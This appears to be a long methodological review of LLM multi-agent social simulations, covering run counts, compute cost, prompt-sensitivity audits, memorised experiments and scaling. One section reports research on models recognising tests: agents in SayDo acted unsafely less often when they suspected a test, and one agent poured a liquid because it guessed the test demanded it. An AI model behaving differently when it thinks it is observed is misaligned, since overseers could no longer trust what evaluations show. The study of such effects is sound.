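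Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. The announcement gives a simpler explanation, that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Comparing crimes per surviving agent across several runs would help separate these explanations.

### What the repeats support

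Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times". They say the numbers varied but each world's broad pattern held, and they present one representative run per world. They don't give the number of repeats or the results of each.

If "several" means three, the bound for any one world is 37%, so three matching runs would be compatible with Grok societies surviving more often than not. The evidence that the model matters is much stronger because it draws on all five worlds. Suppose each configuration had three runs, and all three showed a pattern distinct to that configuration. If the choice of model made no difference, randomly shuffling the 15 runs would produce such a perfect match between patterns and configurations about once in 1.4 million tries. With two runs per configuration, it would happen about once in 945 tries.

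This calculation depends on the researchers having labelled the runs fairly. They used deliberately coarse categories, such as "collapse" and "stable deliberative governance", but don't say whether they knew which model produced each run when they labelled it. Counting the survivors in every repeat would not require judgement of this kind. These models probably produce different societies in this town, but there is no way to tell whether 683 crimes is typical for Gemini or how much that number varies between runs.

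The researchers also have an interest in the result. They work for Emergence AI, which *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. In their announcement, they conclude that AI systems need formally verified safety architectures and invite others to collaborate on evaluating models, so striking differences between models help the company's case. Outsiders can check the representative runs because the company has released their logs and the prompts. The listed release doesn't include logs of the other runs, so readers can't check the company's claim that those runs agreed with the representative ones.

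Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims and say that the study does not rank models. Angelo's article nevertheless names a winner in its title and reports the results as five simulations, one per world, without mentioning the repeats.

### The same models in mixed company

One of the study's main conclusions is that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours as well as its model. This is based on comparing the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the mixed world with the share in the world where every agent used that model.

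| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violations when alone with its own kind | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

The change for Claude comes from a single agent, Kade. In the mixed world, Kade threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Those three violations in 4,122 actions are a rate of 0.07%. In the Claude world, Kade broke no rules but took only 1,826 actions. At the mixed-world rate, it would have had about a one in four chance of breaking none. The other nine agents in the Claude world also broke no rules, which strengthens the comparison, but Kade's three violations were all part of one quarrel, so the difference between the worlds is a single incident. It shows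 that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, but gives almost no information about how often.

The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. With that much variation between agents on the same model, a drop in the average from 5.3% to 4.2% could easily be due to chance.

Grok's tenfold drop is more impressive. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the example set by a mostly law-abiding population. But the mixed world used Grok for only three of the ten roles, while the Grok world used it for all of them, including the conflict mediator, whose instructions include the phrase "physical confrontations". The two averages therefore cover different roles as well as different populations. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would remove the difference in roles, and repeating the comparison over several runs would show whether the drop is reliable.

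### Experiments with more repeats

Twenty runs per setting, as in Geb, are enough to catch most common failures. In Channon's earlier experiments, eight of 40 Geb populations died out or got stuck. If that is the true rate, the chance of seeing no failures is about 50% with three runs and about 1% with 20.

LaBar and Adami ran Avida 100 times per setting, enough to estimate the risk of extinction as well as detect it. At the smallest population size, 47 of the 100 populations went extinct, which puts the true rate between about 37% and 57%. With only three runs, they would have had a 15% chance of seeing no extinctions.

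Replacing the language model with a lookup table makes it possible to run the naming game even more times. With 20 runs, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so a word that wins 63% of the time is hard to tell from one that wins half the time. With 1,000 runs, the margin is three points. The table also let Passaro and colleagues continue each game for up to 100,000 rounds, which could mean 10 billion interactions for 100,000 agents. But extra runs average out only the luck of who meets whom and what they choose, and any mistake in the table affects every run.

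Runs at different group sizes can support one another if a formula connects them. Tanaka ran five naming games at each size, which would give a lower bound of only 55% even if all five agreed. But one fitted value described the growth of agreement across all 45 runs of each model. That is better evidence for the formula than five runs could give for a result at any one size.

### What a large group costs

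A researcher with a fixed budget has to divide it between agents, run length and repeats. In the neutral naming game, larger groups are especially expensive because they also need longer runs. By Tanaka's formula, the number of interactions needed to bring the measure of agreement, U, up to a threshold U* is about

(mN²/a²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)].

With two labels, one label per message, an adaptation rate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.9, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.61. At that threshold, about 95% of the group's choices go to one label.

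| Group size | Interactions to reach the threshold | Rounds | Runs for the price of one with 800 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 2,600 | 320 | 10,000 |
| 24 | about 23,000 | 970 | 1,100 |
| 800 | about 26 million | 32,000 | 1 |

The adaptation rate is a value Tanaka used in simulations, not a measurement of a language model, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The ratios still depend on the version of the game. If the number of interactions grew as N^1.5, as in the classic game that De Nobili and colleagues use for comparison, one run with 800 agents would take as many interactions as about 190 runs with 24.

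Large groups need fewer interactions to agree when there is a bias, because they no longer have to wait for agreement to arise by chance. With the weak bias h = 0.01, Tanaka's equations imply that 800 agents need roughly 1.2 million interactions instead of 26 million. The same 1.2 million interactions would still be enough for about 50 neutral runs with 24 agents.

### What an agent-day costs

A field experiment in California gives a rough idea of how much computation a run can take when agents do more than exchange labels. In June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village, offered participants personal AI agents that could read the village calendar, recommend events and arrange introductions by negotiating with other people's agents. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents processed 17.5 billion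 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) in four weeks.

If all 239 agents had run for the full 28 days, the total would be about 6,700 agent-days, at 2.6 million tokens each. The true figure per active agent-day is probably higher, because many people stayed for only a few days and some agents started late. At one dollar per million tokens, the minimum cost would be $2.60 per agent-day, or $17,500 in total. The agents used up their shared credits, even though each was only trying to help its own user.

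The figure seems to be the right order of magnitude for Emergence World too. Kade took about 275 actions a day in the mixed world, so 2.6 million tokens a day would be roughly 9,500 per action. That is plausible, because the program gives the model the agent's role, memories, relationships and surroundings every time the agent acts.

The village was also a single run, though its agents held 11,593 negotiations and 147 of the suggested introductions led to a conversation between the people involved. All the negotiations shared the same matching system, calendar and pool of participants, so many could change at once if the credits ran out or a popular event filled everyone's evening. Those numbers describe that village well but can't show how much another village would differ.

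Cosmos Institute calls the experiment "an initial field test" and wants to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture. If all three take place in the same village, people and agents will carry information between them. Separate villages would avoid this, but each condition would need at least four. With only three per condition, the difference between two conditions would not be significant at the 5% level even if every village in one scored higher than every village in the other.

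The next table shows other ways to use 6,700 agent-days, assuming every agent-day costs the same. In practice, an agent-day may cost more in a large world, where each agent has more messages to read.

| Agents per run | Days per run | Number of runs | Lower bound if every run agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | 28 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 15 | 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 15 | 44 | 93% |
| 10 | 5 | 133 | 98% |

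The tokens from one village would therefore be enough for about 44 runs of the size used in Emergence World, or eight for each of its five worlds. Using the same tokens for more, shorter runs gives more certainty about what happens early on. Five-day runs would have been long enough to see the Grok world die out, but no number of them would have captured Kade's retaliation or any of the deceptions in the Claude world.

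### When many small worlds are better than one large one

Small worlds are usually better for finding out whether an outcome reflects a bias or luck. With the weak bias from before, the favoured label wins 60% of the time in groups of eight and 77% in groups of 24. Groups of 24 need about 14 runs to put the favoured label, on average, two standard errors above an even split, which takes about 320,000 interactions at the neutral rate. Groups of eight need about 100 runs, but only about 260,000 interactions in total, because each run takes far fewer interactions.

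The total compute is similar because smaller groups need more runs, in proportion to 1/N², but each run takes less compute, in proportion to N². Below the crossover size, a researcher looking for a weak bias therefore gains little by making the groups larger.

A single run of 800 agents would take about 1.2 million interactions, and the favoured label would almost certainly win. But the researcher couldn't tell from that run that the label was favoured, because an unbiased group would pick it half the time. The researcher would need a second and third large run to start to show that the result is reliable. Further repeats add little once a group is large enough to produce the same outcome every time, but the researcher needs repeats to find out whether the group is that large.

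Several small worlds are also as good as one large world of the same total size for finding a single rare innovation. In the earlier example, a useful variant has a 5% advantage and a mutation rate of one in a million, and a successful copy takes about 10,500 generations to appear in a population of 1,000. Ten separate populations of 100 together produce the same number of variants, so the first success among them takes equally long on average. The ten populations also provide ten histories to compare.

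### When small worlds cannot replace a large one

That equality disappears when an innovation needs several steps, because a step taken in one world doesn't help the others. If five such variants have to take over one after another, the population of 1,000 typically needs about 50,000 generations. The first of the ten small populations to finish typically needs about 230,000, although the total number of individuals is the same.

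Splitting one large world into several smaller ones can also reduce variety. By Mahfoud's formula, a world needs about 1,200 individuals to keep 100 equally supported niches filled for 100 generations. Ten worlds of 120 would each lose many of their niches, and none would contain the full set of interactions. Similarly, in Geb, a world with room for only one or two species can't show what happens when ten compete, no matter how many times you run it.

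More repeats at a single group size are misleading if the outcome changes with group size. With the Llama agents that Flint and colleagues studied, a thousand runs in groups of five would give a precise estimate of a preference for "straight" over "gay", but that preference reverses in groups of six.

A researcher who doesn't know whether the outcome changes with the size of the world can spend most of the budget on small worlds and keep some for a few larger ones. If outcomes already differ among small worlds of two or three sizes, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on larger ones. If they don't, a large run with a different outcome is still informative, because the small runs have shown how much variation to expect from chance.

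## Errors that larger and longer experiments do not remove

Repeating an experiment reduces random error, which comes from chance differences between runs, but not systematic error, which pushes every run in the same direction. If the wording of a prompt makes agents more cooperative, running the experiment a thousand times, or with 10,000 agents instead of ten, does not reduce that bias.

### More precise and still wrong

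Suppose a kind of agent would cooperate half the time in real use, but the wording of an experiment raises this to 60%. The table shows what a researcher unaware of this effect would find.

| Independent runs | Typical 95% confidence interval | Chance that the interval includes the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | 87% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | practically 0 |
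| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | practically 0 |

With 20 runs, the answer is vague but usually allows for the truth. With 1,000 runs, it is precise and wrong. The typical error of an average over k runs is

√(b² + σ²/k),

where b is the systematic error and σ is the standard deviation between runs. Here b is 10 percentage points and σ is 49, so the two parts are equal at 24 runs. A hundred runs bring the typical error down to 11 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 10.

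Even in a very large population, human prompting can be mistaken for agents acting on their own, as happened on Moltbook. In its first weeks, posts in which agents founded a religion or declared hostility to humanity attracted worldwide attention. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 14 days of posts to find out whether people were behind them. Most of these agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly and 55% irregularly. None of the six viral stories that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account.

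Irregular posting can have causes other than human involvement, and it wasn't related to the signs of involvement that Li looked for in the text of the posts. The best evidence linking the two comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 88% were irregular. But an owner who quickly notices a shutdown doesn't necessarily dictate posts. Studying ten times as many accounts under the same rules would have left the same doubt about who was writing.

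### Small changes to the set-up

In simulations that contain only agents, details that seem unimportant can cause systematic errors. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) and extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). They use "butterfly effect" to mean that a small change in the set-up spreads through the agents' interactions and alters the collective outcome.

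Their first test was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five and the other gets nothing. The prompt described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

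GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% with the bulleted list. A researcher who used only the paragraph could have run thousands of games and become more and more certain that these agents nearly always cooperate.

The next table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of edit produced in the October results. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

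| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Interaction between agents often made the effect larger. Against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the change was 75 points. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek, so, as in the naming game, results from single agents don't reliably predict how groups behave.

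The second test was a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, they could post, repost, reply or do nothing. When the researchers rewrote the agents' descriptions from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same agent only 55% of the time. Stance assortativity, a measure of how much agents interact with those who share their views, fell by 0.19. This change was similar in size to the effect of starting with a network in which like-minded agents were more often connected, which raised the measure by about 0.15 in the May version, from 0.142 to 0.287.

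The two versions differ on other details, even for the same model, so robustness tests evidently need repeating too. In the May version, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten recommended posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the October version, the number of recommended posts made almost no difference for GPT-5.2, but activity mattered for all four models.

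Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a wider set of tests on twelve smaller open models. Reversing the order of two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. But such extreme cases were uncommon. Changes in presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a selfish personality or a request to reason step by step.

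### Auditing a result

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers check their results with a list of 13 features that could affect them. Eight belong to the design, such as the model, the network and the length of memory. The other five concern presentation, such as layout and the order of instructions. An accompanying audit card asks researchers to:

1. state the claim;
2. decide which changes are relevant to it;
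3. specify in advance what would count as the same result;
4. report how much each change mattered;
5. limit the claim accordingly.

The claim that an echo chamber forms can still hold if it forms only when like-minded agents start out connected, provided the claim is limited to that condition. But if the echo chamber forms only when the descriptions use bullet points, the result probably depends on how the researcher built the simulation.

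One objection is the number of runs required. Testing one alternative for each of the 13 features, with 30 runs each, would add 390 runs to an experiment that originally had 30, and that is for only one model. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can start with the features most likely to affect their claim. They would ask for less evidence from a study that explores an idea than from one that recommends a policy.

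A cheaper method is to vary the wording between runs, which turns part of the systematic error into random error. Suppose that the standard deviation of results is 20 points between equally reasonable wordings and 10 points between runs of the same wording. Thirty runs with one wording then have a typical error of about 20 points, while thirty runs split evenly among ten wordings have a typical error of about 7. Varying the wording doesn't reduce errors that all ten wordings share, such as those caused by telling the agents what the researcher hopes to find.

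### Prompts that contain the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), in its September 2026 version, reports that such prompts are common. It audits 576 simulations from 350 papers, all of which used groups of language-model agents to study social behaviour. Its percentages exclude studies that didn't report enough to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it | Importance for claims about AI agents |
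|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% | Matters if the real agents differ |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 93% | Essential for claims about groups |
| Memory | Agents keep information between rounds | 84% | Matters if the real agents have memories |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 47% | Essential |
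| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 38% | Matters if recognition changes behaviour |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data on people | 36% | Unnecessary |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles. To test for minimal control, the auditors used six recent models to judge whether each study's prompts steered agents towards the expected result. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the studies. That figure is uncertain because GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 only 27%. The models' verdicts also agreed only moderately with human ones, partly because models tended to count ordinary personality traits as steering.

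Some steering of the agents is hard to avoid. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) imagine 100 language-model agents who talk once per simulated year and decide whether to adopt a new product. Without instructions, the agents might chat about the weather or never end the conversation. The researcher therefore limits the conversation and tells them to discuss the product and base their decision on earlier conversations. Each instruction makes the simulation more workable but leaves less up to the agents. One short conversation also has to represent a year of social life, and simulating more years doesn't make that more realistic.

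The auditors repeated five published experiments after removing the faults they had found.

| Experiment | Problem in the original | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | The prompt told agents to show confirmation bias | The share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents received a list of who liked whom | The share of groups that fitted a well-known theory fell from 61% to 34% |
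| Passing a message along a chain of 15 agents | The prompt told agents to be as accurate as possible | Messages became distorted faster |
| Following the majority | The prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | New agents saw how many friends everyone had | The pattern largely held: a few agents still collected many friends |

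Some of the redesigns also changed the task. In the second experiment, agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom, and they may have been bad at it. But when the auditors tested the changes separately, letting agents talk made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share by 26 points. That is fairly good evidence that recognition mattered in this case. The auditors chose these five studies because each had broken a principle and released its code, so the five can't show how many of the other 571 results would change.

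### Claims about people and claims about AI

The audit covers claims about human behaviour and exempts studies of only how a given group of machines behaves. This exemption makes sense for some of the principles. If a company deploys 1,000 identical agents, identical agents are the right ones to test, and there is no need to compare them with people.

The exemption goes too far when applied to minimal control. If researchers tell agents to distrust outsiders and the agents do so, the experiment has tested whether they follow instructions. A result is evidence of what agents do unprompted only if the instructions didn't already contain it. In Smallville, the researchers supplied the idea of a party but didn't tell the other agents to spread the news, so only the spread of the news is evidence of unprompted behavior.

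A longer run may even make claims about people less accurate. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common fund. In the first round, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do, roughly half of what they had. People then usually reduce their contributions, but only one of the models did, and by the last round none matched the human level.

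### Agents that recognise a test

To test for unawareness, the PIMMUR auditors gave six models the instructions from each study and asked them to work out its purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models such as GPT-4o. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the choice of studies, but more capable models probably recognise more experiments.

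Recognition was much rarer for open-ended agent societies (25%) than for strategic games (84%). This is encouraging for open-ended experiments, but it rests on only eight studies, five of which had prompts that steered the agents. It also doesn't rule out that agents could recognise that their town is simulated without identifying the theory being tested.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations or coding sessions. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores are closer to an upper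 limit on what agents notice on their own than to a measure of it.

Recognizing a test causes an error only if it changes what agents do. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. This is only a correlation, and the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one case, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, guessed that the test required it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

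The size of the error also depends on how often agents suspect a test. Across all models, agents mentioned this suspicion in 19% of the tasks that needed a single answer and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. If suspicion reduces unsafe actions by 15 percentage points, these rates would lower the measured share of unsafe actions by about three points and one point respectively. The error could be larger if models recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

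Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect of recognising a test varied in size and direction between models, and a study that found at most small effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

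Adding agents wouldn't help if agents recognize that they are in a simulation, because copies of one model are likely to notice the same clues. A longer run could reduce the problem or make it worse. A detailed world may become more convincing over time, but an agent that writes "this is a simulation" in its memory on the first day may read that note every day afterwards.

### Memorised experiments

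Language models are trained on text about many of the experiments that researchers now run on them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may therefore be reproducing a known result instead of developing a convention. They described the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat the same choice. Fewer predicted that the players would all settle on one choice.

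Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They had chosen this game because all the names are equally good, so knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win. They also asked models how many players were involved, and every answer was two. An agent that stuck to the first name that worked with one partner would make agreement across a larger group harder. A memorised script also wouldn't easily explain why groups of different models favour different names, or why a few stubborn agents can overturn an agreement.

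This answer explains which name wins better than it explains why the groups agree at all. Models could have learned the rule "repeat what worked" from the literature, and that rule favours agreement. The rule's origin matters less for a claim about AI, because deployed agents have the same training and may apply the same rule when they need to coordinate. Behaviour specific to one model is also what the researcher wants to measure. A controlled game can still show how memory or group size changes the outcome, even if the agents recognise the game. The remaining risk is that agents behave differently in real situations that don't look like a textbook game.

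Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the objection is stronger for games with a well-known result, such as the ultimatum game. In this game, one player offers a share of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. In informal tests of the game, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

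Bin Tareaf tested for memorised behaviour by changing the payoffs. In the altered game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100. An agent that followed the payoffs would reject anything lower, whereas one that followed the familiar human pattern would accept 33 or 37. All twelve models faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only the one trained for reasoning switched from rejecting to accepting in the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the memorised pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, which fits neither explanation.

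Another sign of memorisation came from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always earned more points. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a familiar pattern in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the agent's score. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers didn't predict how they played. Interviews like Barrie and Törnberg's are therefore weak evidence that recognition causes the behaviour. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so newer and larger models might follow the payoffs more closely.

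In the benchmark's naming game, six models agreed as early as the test could detect. In the five whose records were available, all of the first twenty interactions matched, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling a convention rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, which Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided by shuffling them. When each agent got its own order, those five models still agreed on a single name but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, so there was some negotiation. More runs with the fixed list could not have revealed the mistake, and the extra test took only a few hours of computing.

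## Carrying a finding from a small experiment to a larger system

A finding can be free of these errors and still hold only for the size, length and model of the experiment that produced it. The system a researcher wants to understand may have more agents, give them far more opportunities to act, or run on a more capable model. The researcher needs separate evidence for each of these differences. For example, knowing how a result changes between 100 and 2,000 agents does not help predict how it will change with a more capable model.

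### Finite-size scaling

Physicists have a similar problem when they simulate a few thousand atoms to learn about a block of metal. Their standard method, finite-size scaling, is to run the simulation at several sizes, measure how the outcome changes, and fit a formula that extends to sizes too large to run. The formula is often a power law,

outcome = c × N^x,

where c and x are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope x, so it makes sense to increase the size by a constant factor, for example 25, 50, 100 and 200.

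In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a simulated financial market. Agents talk over a social network and trade for 30 simulated days, while a few harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it. A run counts as a collapse if the harmful information reaches much of the society and prices or trading are severely disrupted. For each of six society sizes, the researchers estimated the share of harmful agents at which half of the runs collapse.

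That share fell from 4.7% with 100 agents to 2.2% with 2,000, while the number of harmful agents rose from about 5 to 44. Someone who had run only the 100-agent society might have predicted 5 harmful agents for the larger one by assuming a constant number, or 94 by assuming a constant share. The fitted exponent for the share is −0.222, so each doubling of the society lowers the critical share by about 14% and raises the critical number by about 71%.

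Extrapolating the power law from the result for 2,000 agents to a million gives a critical share of about 0.55%, or 5,500 harmful agents. But a curve that levels off at 1.5%, which gives about 15,000, can pass through the same two end points and stay within a quarter of a percentage point of the power law in between. Finding out which curve is right requires either very precise measurements or experiments with larger societies.

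The trend held with rule-based agents, partly rule-based agents, and five other language models. It is less clear that the exponent would hold in another kind of society. When Zhang and colleagues gave messages a wider reach, societies collapsed at a lower share of harmful agents, but making agents more conformist had little effect. Of three other kinds of market manipulation, two also produced a sharp transition, and the third caused no collapse in the range tested.

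For predicting how a larger system will behave, testing a wide range of group sizes matters more than fitting the data closely. De Nobili and colleagues warn that their naming-game exponents describe only the groups of 50 to 150 that they ran, and that finding the true exponents would take groups at least ten times larger. With a threefold range of sizes, a 10% measurement error at one end changes the exponent by about 0.09, which puts the prediction off by about 50% after a hundredfold extrapolation. With a thirtyfold range, the same error would put it off by about 14%.

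Each population size also needs enough repeat runs. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) predicts that runs differ less from one another as the population grows. Its test used two runs each at populations of 5, 50 and 500, and the fitted slope was close to zero, at −0.04. A standard deviation calculated from two runs is typically off by about three quarters of its value, so this test could easily have missed a real decline in variation between runs.

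Exponents also differ between models. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on square grids, measured how strongly the group's overall opinion fluctuated when it was least stable, and found a different exponent for each of three small models. For one version of Llama, the fluctuation measure grew roughly as the square root of the number of agents, so it would be ten times as high in a group a hundred times larger. The same increase in group size would leave the measure unchanged if the agents were independent, and would multiply it by a hundred under the strongest kind of collective behaviour.

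A formula fitted in one regime can fail completely in another, for example on the other side of the crossover size in a naming game. No curve fitted to Llama groups of up to five would have predicted that their preference for "straight" reverses at six. A useful check is to leave the largest size out of the fit and predict its result before running it. If the prediction is wrong, the formula already fails at sizes that can be tested, while a correct prediction supports extrapolating somewhat further, though probably not a thousand times further.

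### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

Another approach is to measure how a single agent responds to each situation it might face and then calculate what a group of such agents would do. The lookup tables that Flint and colleagues used for the naming game are an example. Itkin generalises the idea in a method with four main steps:

1. Work out what each agent in the simulation can see and remember.
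2. Ask a language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, using the simulation's own prompts.
3. Fit a simple formula, with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers, to those decisions.
4. Replace every agent with the formula and run the society at any size on a laptop.

Before fitting anything, the researcher should check that the result depends on the agents' behaviour. Itkin did this for EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, a link between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. But households that decide at random whether to work give −0.998, because the number of people working almost entirely determines output in this economy. Matching the law is therefore no evidence that the households behave realistically.

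The correlation between unemployment and inflation depends on how the agents behave. It was −0.619 in the original simulation. When DeepSeek had to reason before deciding, formulas fitted to its decisions gave −0.665, but related models with the same prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. The correlation also depends on the number of households. In a version with a shorter prompt, it strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. Matching a published figure therefore means little unless the number of agents is also the same.

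The simplest calculation replaces the whole population with one average agent. Its accuracy depends mainly on what agents can see. If they all react to the same public figure, such as the inflation rate, their differences average out and the error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each community sees its own news, adding agents to each community eventually stops reducing the error, and only adding more communities reduces it further. If agents react to their own neighbours, the error may even grow with N.

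A curved response causes a different error. Suppose 50% of agents work if they think the wage is 3, 90% if they think it is 5, and everyone if they think it is 7. The true wage is 5, but half of the agents believe it is 3 and half believe it is 7. The average agent has the right belief and would work 90% of the time, yet only 75% of the population works. More agents don't reduce this 15-point error. If b is the size of such an error and v is the variance that each agent's misperception adds, the prediction stops improving at a population of about

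N* = v/b².

Itkin tested these predictions on responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. For spending, where the response was almost straight, all five predictions held and N* was about 25,000. For work, where the response was strongly curved, two of the five failed. The error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200 because N* was only about 29. Itkin explained this only after seeing the result, but then used the same curvature to predict correctly how the error would change with the number of communities. Itkin stored the advance predictions together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm which came first.

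Two other cases show the need to measure more than the agents. In a version of Smallville with fitted agents, the party invitation reached an average of 11.4 of 25 agents, close to the original 13, assuming each agent had about six acquaintances. With four acquaintances it reached about 7 agents, and with ten it reached about 19. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, fitted traders followed trends and copied one another as expected, but prices lacked the extreme swings of the original. The swings appeared only when Itkin made prices react more strongly to trades. The strength of that reaction is a property of the market, so it can't be learned by questioning traders.

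### Why the number of contacts matters

Most of Itkin's tests don't compare the fitted agents with a full society of language-model agents. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, made that comparison for 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post. Each agent learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post and answers yes or no. If it declines, it decides again when more of those accounts share it.

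Let f(m, k) be the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so. The researchers measured it with 200 queries for every combination, for agents with up to 155 contacts. An agent whose sharing contacts have gradually increased to m has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

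For example, if the probabilities at the first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 40%, the agent has a 57% chance of having shared by the third. Putting F into an existing theory of how behaviour spreads on networks gives the fraction of the population that ends up sharing.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Some agreement was inevitable, because the agents had no memory and the researchers had measured everything in their prompts. The result when the researchers left something out is more informative.

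When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on this fraction were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on networks with hubs. Part of this error arose because the researchers gave every number of contacts equal weight in the average, although few agents had many contacts. Other ways of averaging still left an error of at least three percentage points on every network.

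Using the averaged response could make a post spread too little or too much. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%, because 82% of agents were persuaded when one of three contacts shared it. The averaged response put the share persuaded at 45% and missed the large cascade. It made the other posts spread too easily. Because the error varies in direction, no standard correction can be applied afterwards.

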